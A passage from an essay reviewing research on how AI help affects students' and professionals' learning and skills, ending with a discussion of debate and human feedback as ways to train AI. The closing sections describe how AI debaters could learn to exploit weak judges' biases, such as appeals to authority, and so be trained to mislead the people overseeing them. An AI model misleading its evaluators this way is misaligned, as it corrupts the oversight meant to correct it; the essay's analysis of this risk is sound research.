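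None of the studies above comes close to this design. The physics survey had enough students but tested their beliefs only once, and Bounajim's random assignment lasted only one session. Nobody appears to have publicly registered such a study either. In July 2026, Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar still listed the effect of sustained AI use on students' beliefs about knowledge as a question for future research.

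A university could start more cheaply by testing a whole entering class, recording how the students use AI, and testing them again a year later. It could check whether students who arrived as dualists went on to use AI more, which would be direct evidence of reverse causation. It could also compare students who began with the same score but used AI differently. Motivation or course choice might still explain some of the difference between them, so the result would be weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But it would be the first to show whether heavy users of answer-giving AI grow more slowly, and not just whether they score lower.

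## What happens to people's own reasoning when AI help is taken away?

Nobody has tracked students' epistemic assumptions through a long period of AI use, but several researchers have run simpler studies in which people work with AI and are then tested without it. These tests measure correct answers and effort rather than views of knowledge, so they can't detect a stall. But they bear on the second half of premise 2, that answer-giving AI removes experiences people would otherwise have had. If people who copied answers did as well afterward as people who worked them out, it would be hard to argue that they had lost anything important by using AI.

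Good studies of this kind are rare. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which produced credible causal evidence.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half could use a GPT-5 chatbot on the first 12. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. It was then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right, so the researchers treated skipping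 as a sign of giving up.

The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did after the AI was taken away.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
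| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Across the three experiments, the AI groups solved fewer problems, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, and skipped more, by 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42. Every difference was statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers, so these rules removed 26 percent of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to drop using a short test that everyone took first, without AI. The gap between the groups in the share of problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

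The remaining difference looks more like missed practice than lost ability. In both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice phase. People in the control group had tried to solve it then, and had seen the solution if they got it wrong. People with the chatbot may only have copied an answer. Liu and colleagues also report that people who used the AI for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the opening test, while the control group stayed level. But the opening test had only one-step problems, and two of the three final problems took more steps. The control group probably stayed level because it had practiced harder problems in between.

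Skipping may matter more than mistakes, because someone who gives up on a problem gets no practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone then feels like more effort. They tested people only right after removing the AI, so the effect might have worn off by the next morning. Participants also faced no penalty for skipping, whereas a student who gives up on an exam question loses marks.

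At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| (Control group) | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, so the harm seems to come from asking for answers. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so people who used it differently may also have differed in other ways. Those who ignored the chatbot scored 12 points higher than the control group, although neither group had help from AI. They were presumably more able or more motivated than average, even though the groups' scores on the opening test did not differ significantly.

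Bastani and colleagues made this comparison in an earlier randomized trial of about 1,000 Turkish high school students, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). During math practice, some students had a GPT-4 chatbot that would solve problems for them, and others had a version that gave hints prepared by teachers. The first chatbot improved practice scores but lowered scores on a closed-book exam in the same 90-minute session by 17 percent, according to Strömberg, Lei and Wu's *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026). The hint-giving version largely avoided this harm, according to *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*. The students who did worse on the exam did not think they had learned less.

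### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues studied students who chose their own AI tools and used them for months or years. In June 2025 the education bureau of a county in central China asked 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80 percent had by the time of the survey. The economists combined the answers with up to 30 months of the same students' records, which covered monthly closed-book exams, weekly homework scores and the time between opening and submitting each assignment.

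Students who use AI may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups' exam scores would prove little. The economists compared changes in scores instead, using a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among students who started using AI) − (change among students who never did)

Both changes are measured from the month before the first group started. Suppose students who began using AI in October averaged 100 in September and 82 in March, while students who never used AI went from 100 to 101 over the same months. The first group fell 18 points and the second rose 1, so the estimated effect is −19 points. Because students started in different months, the economists calculated this effect separately for each starting month and averaged the results.

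The calculation gives the effect of AI only if the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but the groups look similar enough to make it plausible. Before the first group started, their exam averages differed by about 0.2 percent and moved in parallel, and their family backgrounds were much the same.

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and an average assignment took them about 45 minutes, down from 64. But their exam scores were 20 percent lower. The drop was about 5 percent for students who reported using AI for an hour or less per week, and about 30 percent for those who reported five hours or more. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and university fell more slowly, probably because these exams cover several years of material.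 Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24 percent lower on the high school entrance exam and 18 percent lower on the university entrance exam.

The economists think most of these students were having AI do their homework. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Of those who had used it for more than five months, 81 percent finished in less time, and they typically scored high on homework and low on exams. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well on exams as non-users who took equally long. These slower users had been average students beforehand, so ability doesn't explain why they did better than other AI users, but parental supervision of their homework might.

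One objection to the study, which the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* suggests, is that some other event could have both lowered a student's grades and led her to use AI. For example, many Chinese parents leave their children behind to work in distant cities, and a child whose parents have just left may stop studying and turn to a chatbot. Similar scores before she started using AI would not rule this out, because the event would change her grades and her AI use at the same time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such large falls almost never happen without AI. Only five students who were not using it saw their scores fall by more than 20 percent over six months. This is good reason to think such events can't explain the whole effect, but they could still explain part of it.

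The effect is also surprisingly large. The loss was 1.4 standard deviations, whereas a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria found a gain of 0.31, according to the World Bank article. Part of the difference arises because the economists averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread between students and so makes any change larger in standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84. Even so, it is odd that students lost a fifth of their exam scores when they saved less than three hours a week on homework, or 5 to 6 percent of their total study time. The economists suggest that homework is an unusually effective kind of practice, that students who skip it also learn less in class, and that they may have handed over other schoolwork too.

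The reported start dates are a more serious problem. Teachers told students to check when they had registered for their AI tools, but nobody verified the answers. Some students said they had started in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the county, came out in August 2023. These students must have misremembered or counted some other software, yet the economists estimate that they had lost about 25 percent by early 2023, more than later starters lost in the same number of months. It is hard to see how AI could have caused that loss. The estimates for two years of use and for the entrance exams are the most vulnerable to these errors, because they depend on students who said they had started by June 2023, when AI use in the county was still low. The 20 percent loss on monthly exams is less vulnerable, since many more students started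 in or after September 2024.

The early dates also make an encouraging result less certain. The estimated loss after five months of use fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025, which the economists take as a sign that students or teachers were adapting. If the early estimates are wrong, students or teachers may have adapted less than the economists think.

I would not put much weight on the exact size of the loss.

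The direction of the effect is easier to believe because the Turkish trial, which used random assignment, found a similar loss, and because students who used AI more had larger losses.

### Time spent thinking alone

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at whether people still think for themselves when help is available. They gave 124 American adults with university degrees a series of puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Everyone began and ended without help. In the 20 minutes between, one group had no AI, while two groups could click a button to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object. Participants earned one point for each puzzle they solved, and each click lost them 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

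For each puzzle, the researchers measured the share of time a person worked before first asking for help, which they call solo share. They then modeled each person's improvement roughly as follows:

improvement = a + b × starting ability + c × solo share

The estimate for *c* was 0.125 (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.246), so people who worked alone for longer improved more. One extra minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster answers at the end. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests, the estimate was almost exactly zero. This makes sense because a request counts the same whether someone clicks at once, having done none of the reasoning, or struggles with the puzzle for three minutes first, having done much of it.

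The evidence for this is still weak. The interval for solo share barely excludes zero and overlaps widely with the interval for requests, so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that one matters more than the other. People also chose when to ask for help, and those who waited longest may have been the ones who enjoyed puzzles.

The randomized comparison avoids that problem but provides little evidence. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute and the group with cheap help by 1.32, a difference that is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. All the groups were equally accurate at the end, but the group with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, which would have made any effect of having access harder to detect.

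### When students learned more with AI

People who have used AI do not always do worse when it is taken away. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. On a test without AI immediately afterward, the students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

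Some of the immediate gain may be due to cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to about a third of the difference. Cheating on that test would not directly explain why the AI group still did better a week later.

The students also wrote a second essay a week later, without AI. Graders who did not know which group a student belonged to gave the AI group marks that were 0.30 standard deviations higher for style and clarity and 0.26 higher for relevance to the question. The AI group's marks for accuracy, evidence and organization were also higher, but not by statistically significant amounts.

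Time spent on the task probably explains much of the contrast with the Chinese study, where students used AI to finish sooner. The Middlebury students could not leave early, so those using AI spent as long on the task as the other group, but with less of that time on writing and more on reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that their results don't imply that AI will raise learning overall, because students outside a laboratory decide how long to study.

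How students used the AI also seems to have mattered. From the chat logs, the researchers judged that 49 percent of AI users had worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, and 32 percent had let it do the work. Students who let the AI do the work wrote much better first essays than the control group, by 0.54 standard deviations, but that advantage had shrunk to 0.02 a week later. Those who had worked with the AI kept most of their gain on the tests. Again, students had chosen for themselves how to use the AI.

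Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments. The average effect of AI was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but Bastani and colleagues' answer-giving chatbot produced a loss of 0.19. Many of the gains came from AI that researchers or teachers had set up as a coach, so the average can't reliably show what happens when students ask for answers.

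### Does lost practice amount to a stall?

These studies are good evidence that people who get answers from AI miss practice and often do worse alone soon afterward. They don't show that anyone's view of knowledge has changed, because nearly all the tests had answer keys.

The reading experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to disputed questions than the fraction problems are. In one of its final problems, an analyst's simulations suggest that a new bus lane would slow most commuters' journeys in the first year. Two economists argue that such lanes pay off over several years, once travelers have changed their routes and habits. Participants have to say how the economists would respond to the analyst. The correct answer is that they would ask her to check whether the delays last.

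A participant can answer this question correctly without deciding who has the better case. A dualist could do it easily, since the answer is in the text and the test writers know it. King and Kitchener's interviewers would have asked the participant to judge the dispute. Losing practice at finding answers in a text may well make a person worse at judging disputes, but the experiment didn't test this.

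In the Chinese results, students lost most in the social sciences, by 27 percent on average, and especially in politics and geography. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from this that AI does the most damage to judgment about contested matters, because these students follow a national curriculum and graders of the entrance exams use detailed scoring guidelines. A student who believes that the textbook has the answer, and has memorized it, can do very well. The lower scores are evidence that students learned less of the course, which is a problem in itself, but students at any of Perry's positions could have received them.

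The Middlebury essays were the most like an ill-structured problem of all the tasks. One prompt asked students to explain the main barriers to carbon capture and argue which was most critical, a question on which informed people disagree. Students who had been allowed AI a week earlier did no worse, and on some measures better, which counts against the idea that any AI help weakens later writing about open questions. But the graders did not assess what students assumed about knowledge. The clearest gains were in style and relevance, and a student could improve in both while still thinking her conclusion was only an opinion.

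Earlier research by Brabeck and Wood found that reflective judgment can rise while critical thinking does not, so a loss of skill doesn't prove that someone's epistemic assumptions have stopped maturing.

All the studies except the Chinese one were also far too short to show a stall, because people used AI for between a few minutes and an hour and a half. The Chinese students used it for long enough that they could in principle have stalled, but nobody interviewed them about disputed questions.

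Lost practice could still lead to a stall, most plausibly by making students less willing to put in effort. In the model that Klopp and colleagues describe, a student has to work to resolve her doubts when experts disagree. If AI has made unaided thinking feel slow and tiring, she may give up sooner and settle for "it's all a matter of opinion." The skipping in Liu and colleagues' experiments would then be a small-scale version of her giving up on a hard question about rent control. For this to happen, the effect would have to last, extend from fractions to disputed questions, and persist when she has something at stake. Nobody has tested any of these conditions.

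Handing homework over to AI could also stall maturation more directly, by sparing students from having to defend their own conclusions. The Chinese data suggest that students hand over a great deal of work when they can, which strengthens the claim that AI removes occasions for defending conclusions. The evidence that these occasions make people mature is weak, and the Chinese data don't add to it.

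There is better evidence that AI help masks what people can do alone than that it stalls their development, at least for ordinary skills. In the Chinese county, homework scores rose while exam scores fell. In the puzzle experiment, the researchers' model used people's performance with AI to predict how well they would do without it, and the predictions were too high. A teacher or employer who saw only the assisted work would have overestimated these people's unaided ability.

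With a small change, the reading experiment could come closer to testing for a stall. After taking the AI away, researchers could ask participants which side of the bus-lane dispute had the better case and why experts might disagree, then score the replies against King and Kitchener's stages. Lower scores in the AI group would show that getting answers from AI can worsen people's reasoning about disputed questions shortly afterward, but not that it slows their maturation.

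## Does checking AI answers teach people to judge them?

Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that people who copy AI answers miss practice at working problems out, but these people may be getting practice that matters more for oversight. Someone who asks a chatbot thirty questions a day gets thirty answers she could check, and checking answers is most of what an evaluator does. On this hopeful view, students who grow up with chatbots should become unusually good evaluators, much as editors learn to spot weak arguments by reading other people's drafts. AI would then replace the experiences it removes with more relevant ones, and premise 2 would matter much less.

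The hopeful view assumes that people do check the answers they receive, and that checking makes them better at it.

### What would count as learning

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out how to test the second assumption. Epistemic transfer is how practice with an AI fact-checking tool affects a person's later ability to judge claims without it. The test must use new claims, so that people can't pass by remembering corrections. It must also come after a delay, for example one to two weeks, because something learned five minutes ago may not last.

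Researchers would first test everyone without AI, then randomly assign them to one of four kinds of practice.

| Practice | What people do |
|---|---|
| Answer-first AI | Read the AI's verdict and explanation, then give their own judgment |
| Evidence-first AI | Read the evidence and commit to a judgment, then see the AI's verdict |
| Active practice | Check similar claims without AI |
| No additional practice | Spend the same time on something unrelated |

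Straight after practice, people in the two AI groups judge some new claims with the AI and some without it, in an order that chance decides. A week or two later, all four groups judge more new claims without it. Trattner calculates two quantities from the results:

transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after AI practice − later unaided accuracy after the comparison activity

tool-removal cost = accuracy with the AI now − accuracy without it now

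In an invented example, people later score 70 percent if they practiced with AI, 70 percent if they practiced alone and 60 percent if they didn't practice. Those who practiced with AI learned something, but no more than they would have learned alone, and their scores drop 20 points whenever the tool is unavailable. Trattner calls this "verification on loan".

People's accuracy when they use an AI doesn't measure their own judgment. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 95 percent of the time will score 95 percent, whether her own judgment is excellent, poor or getting worse.

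The version of the test most relevant to epistemic maturation would use what Trattner calls far transfer, in which people practice on one subject and then judge claims about another. Someone who had only become familiar with housing statistics would be little better at judging claims about immigration. Even this version would score only people's verdicts, not their reasons for reaching them.

### A month of conversations about fake news

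*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to such a test over several weeks. Of the 105 American and British adults recruited, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants saw four news headlines with pictures, two real and two generated by AI, and judged which were real. They then discussed each one with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to talk them out of any mistake. Afterward, they judged the same items again and then rated new ones without the chatbot.

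Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when people used the chatbot. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to it, is the best measure of lasting skill. That accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers detected no improvement, though they can't rule out a small one.

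Rani and colleagues put more weight on the items that people rated alone just after the conversations. Accuracy on these fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. They suspect short-term dependence on the chatbot or tiredness. But no group went through the same sessions without AI, so the decline may have had a cause unrelated to AI, such as boredom by the third session.

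In some ways the study was a fair test of the hopeful view, because participants committed to a judgment before each conversation and the chatbot then told them whether it agreed. But they discussed only 12 items in a month, which is very little practice. They also had almost no chance to catch the chatbot making a mistake, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong. Agreeing with it was the best strategy, and participants mostly did. They gave up their first judgment in 81 percent of the conversations where it was wrong and kept it in 99 percent of those where it was right.

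How the chatbot responded may have made a difference. People whose conversations included guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes unaided at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46), while those who got the answer immediately tended to be worse (−0.31). The researchers looked at 21 such features, so chance could easily have produced some of the correlations. The chatbot may also have asked people more questions when they were already doing well.

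### Learning to find errors in code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did include a group without AI. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI. The quiz focused on understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors, which are skills a person needs to supervise an AI that writes code. The researchers left out questions on writing code.

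The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but a plausible explanation is that people without AI got more practice at finding mistakes. They ran into three times as many errors while they worked, the trade publication PPC Land reports, and had to fix them alone. The code the AI wrote usually worked, so inspecting it gave the AI group little such practice, although on the hopeful view it should have made them do best on these questions.

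The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
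| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who had the AI check their work scored lowest and took longest. Their repeated checking might have made them look like the most careful users, but the AI was doing it for them. However, the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who understood least may have turned to the AI because they most needed help with errors.

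The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show how long the difference lasts. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have discouraged people with AI from stopping to learn. A programmer on a real project would have more reason to understand her code.

Programming also makes it easier to learn from mistakes, because faulty code often stops with an error message, while someone reading a misleading paragraph on rent control gets no such warning.

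### Doctors who already had the skill

Programmers new to a library are beginners, but experts may also lose skills when they use AI. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy. Some clinics use AI that draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced such a tool. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before the tool arrived and 22.4 percent of 648 afterward.

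The study by Budzyń and colleagues was not randomized, so the fall could have other causes. Sánchez mentions changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and existing trends. The association remained after adjustment for known differences, but unrecorded differences could still explain it. The study also covered only one country, and six months is too short to show that a loss lasts.

A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

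| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after using it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, so a modest gain or loss could have gone unnoticed.

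The two studies may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors had become less watchful but had not lost the skill.

Either way, the tool gave experienced doctors constant practice at checking but did not make them better at working without it. They practiced judging what the AI had marked, while both studies tested whether they could find things nobody had marked. Evaluators need both abilities, because an AI's answer can contain a false statement or leave out the best evidence against its conclusion. Omissions seem especially hard to catch. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted scans with and without AI. For cancers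 the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without its prompts and 39 percent with them.

Unlike these experts, students who never acquired a skill have no earlier results to compare their work with, and an expert who loses a skill can probably relearn it faster than a beginner could learn it. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) add a third possibility, mis-skilling, in which a person learns something flawed and takes it for real competence. They cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed patients less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right.

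Training with AI need not prevent people from learning, though. Pedersen's less experienced doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so the study provides little evidence about complete beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) provide more relevant evidence in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI, and those who had trained with it did better later. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors. Spotting polyps is also a visual skill, and AI may teach it more easily by pointing at examples than it can teach reasoning by writing conclusions.

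### How often people accept wrong answers

The hopeful view also assumes that people check answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this by giving 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People consulted it more than half the time. In the first of three experiments, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made them more confident, even after it had misled them.

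Some people who accept a wrong answer from an AI would otherwise have realized they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that, with no money at stake, people with access to faulty AI advice answered more questions than people without it but gave correct answers about a third as often, so they must have abandoned some correct answers of their own. Paying people for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and overrule it more. Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback after each puzzle, which raised accuracy overall, but people still did worse when the chatbot was wrong.

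Feedback made a much bigger difference in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five with a chatbot and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. The table shows how often it then persuaded them on the fifth question.

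| | Chatbot had been right | Chatbot had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| People did not see it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people did not become more suspicious after four bad arguments in a row. The questions were hard, and students in a preliminary test had scored 47 percent on them with two options to choose from, so participants had little knowledge to check the arguments against.

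With feedback, people learned mostly whether to trust this chatbot. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues found little sign that true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, except among people who had begun very confident. A good track record made conversations more persuasive, and it had about the same effect on bare hints such as "The correct answer is: A". Participants seem to have judged the source more than the arguments. A dualist can do that, since she already believes that the task is to find the right authority.

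A track record is also less useful when an AI is right about most things and wrong about a few. That may be why feedback helped less in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where the same chatbot was right on one puzzle and wrong on the next. People who use chatbots every day get much the same mix of right and wrong answers.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. They had presumably built up that resistance by reading scans without AI. Instruction about AI may not replace such experience. In another trial, all 44 physicians had completed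 a 20-hour course in AI literacy, but wrong suggestions from a chatbot still worsened their reasoning. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

### When checking teaches

People probably learn the most from checking AI answers when they commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's, find out afterward whether they were right, and see enough errors to learn what errors look like. No experiment has varied all three conditions, and the evidence for each is uneven.

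Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer makes sense because someone who has no view can learn from feedback only whether the AI was right. But committing first doesn't seem to be enough, since Rani and colleagues' participants always did so and did not detectably improve. Trattner also reports a study in which 552 American adults practiced on ten health claims. About eight days later, those who had committed first were no better at judging new claims unaided than those who had seen the AI's answer first, and may have been slightly worse. The AI in that study was always right, so neither group had practiced catching its mistakes.

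As AI improves, evaluators see fewer errors. Suppose an evaluator checks 50 answers a day. If 2 percent are wrong, she sees one error a day, and if 0.2 percent are wrong, she sees one every two working weeks. The remaining errors are also likely to be subtle. She will miss some of them, and unless somebody tells her, each missed error will look like further evidence that the AI can be trusted.

On disputed questions, such as the one about immigration policy, she can't look up whether she was right. Her company could tell her how often she agrees with other raters, but she might only learn to predict their choices. To learn to judge the arguments, she would need someone to tell her what was wrong with her reasons.

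## Do evaluators need reflective judgment?

An evaluator who can't explain why one argument is better than another might still do her job well enough by relying on her knowledge of the subject, or by agreeing with the AI whenever she is unsure, since it is usually right. According to premise 4, that isn't enough on disputed questions, which need epistemically mature evaluators. Whether the premise is true depends partly on what a company does with her verdicts.

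### How a verdict trains an AI

The simplest method is to ask people many times which of two answers is better. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes how a model learns to predict these choices, and the company then trains its AI to give answers that the model rates highly. The model rates many answers that nobody reads, so it also copies people's consistent mistakes. If a tenth of the evaluators choose at random, their votes mostly cancel out, but if they always prefer the answer that mentions a university, the AI learns to mention universities.

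Approving a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first mistake teaches an AI that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

When a question is too hard for an evaluator to answer alone, she needs help from an AI that may be wrong or misleading. Researchers have mainly compared two ways of giving that help. In consultancy, one AI argues for one answer, and the evaluator, or judge, may question it before she decides. In many experiments, researchers assign the answer so that the AI argues for the wrong one half the time. Consultancy mostly serves as a baseline because it resembles ordinary rating, where a person hears only one side. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner.

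The company rewards the debaters only for winning, so debate works as a training method only if telling the truth is the best way to win. Irving and Askell use a debate about where to go on vacation to illustrate why it might be. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to see that the reply answers the objection, which she can do without knowing anything about passports beforehand.

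### The threshold conjecture

Suppose the winner of a debate gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets −1. If the judge picks the honest debater with probability *q*, then

average reward for honesty = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

A judge who is right 60 percent of the time gives honesty an average reward of 0.2, but one who is right 40 percent of the time gives it −0.2 and so trains the AI to mislead her.

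But *q* changes, because the debaters learn which arguments work on her. Irving and Askell conjecture that this learning makes good judges better and bad judges worse. If a judge drops a bias once somebody points it out, honest debaters will learn to point it out, and she will judge more accurately than she could alone. If she welcomes whatever confirms her bias, dishonest debaters will learn to supply it. Debate would then improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the verdicts of those below it.

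Irving and Askell call this threshold only an intuition and give reasons to doubt it. The region between clear success and clear failure could be very large. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They do not know whether most people are above or below it, and think only experiments could settle this.

If Irving and Askell are right that judges need to reach a threshold of ability, a stall of a few tenths of a stage could matter a great deal for a judge near that threshold. It would make little difference if accuracy rose smoothly with maturity. The argument assumes that reflective judgment is part of the ability judges need, but Irving and Askell wrote about biases and reasoning in general, not about stages of development.

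### One debate, three judges

In an invented example, two AIs debate whether a food coloring damages DNA in the amounts people eat. Nine teams have tested it on animals. Seven put it in the animals' food and found no damage. Two injected it at several hundred times the amount anyone eats and found damage.

Debater A argues that the coloring is probably safe in normal amounts and explains why the two injection studies came out differently. Debater B argues that it is harmful, because the national food agency has banned it and forty professors have signed a letter in support. Debater A replies that the agency banned it as a precaution because it could not rule out harm, and quotes the sentence in the decision that says so. Debater B replies that nobody knows more about food colorings than the agency's scientists.

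Debater A has the better case. The table shows how people at three of King and Kitchener's stages might judge the debate, and what the debaters would learn from each verdict.

| Stage | Verdict | Her reason | What the verdict rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B wins | The agency and the professors must know. | Citing impressive authorities, whatever they actually concluded |
| 4 | A tie | Nobody can prove it either way, so both views are equally valid. | Nothing. If she has to choose, she rewards the side she already favored. |
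| 7 | A wins | A's account fits all nine studies, and B's ignores seven of them. She would reconsider if a feeding study found damage. | Explaining evidence that seems to conflict, and quoting sources accurately |

These verdicts are inferences from the stage descriptions, not experimental results. Real people also mix stages, so the same judge might reason at stage 4 about food and stage 6 about the news.

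If this inference is right and a company pools many verdicts, training could favor appeals to authority even when most of the judges don't reason that way. Suppose that 30 of 100 judges are at stage 2, 50 at stage 4 and 20 at stage 7, and that the stage 4 judges have to choose and split evenly. Debater A gets 45 votes, so the average reward for the better argument is −0.1. If 20 of the stage 4 judges had reached stage 7, Debater A would get 55 votes and the reward would be +0.1.

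A stage 2 judge can still be right. Food agencies are usually more reliable than people who disagree with them, and a judge who always sided with the relevant authority might do better than an amateur who tried to weigh the studies herself. The judge's method fails once the debaters have learned how she decides. Both will then cite authorities, and she can only choose between them by how impressive they sound. Her accuracy before the debaters' training would therefore overstate how well she could supervise the AI afterward.

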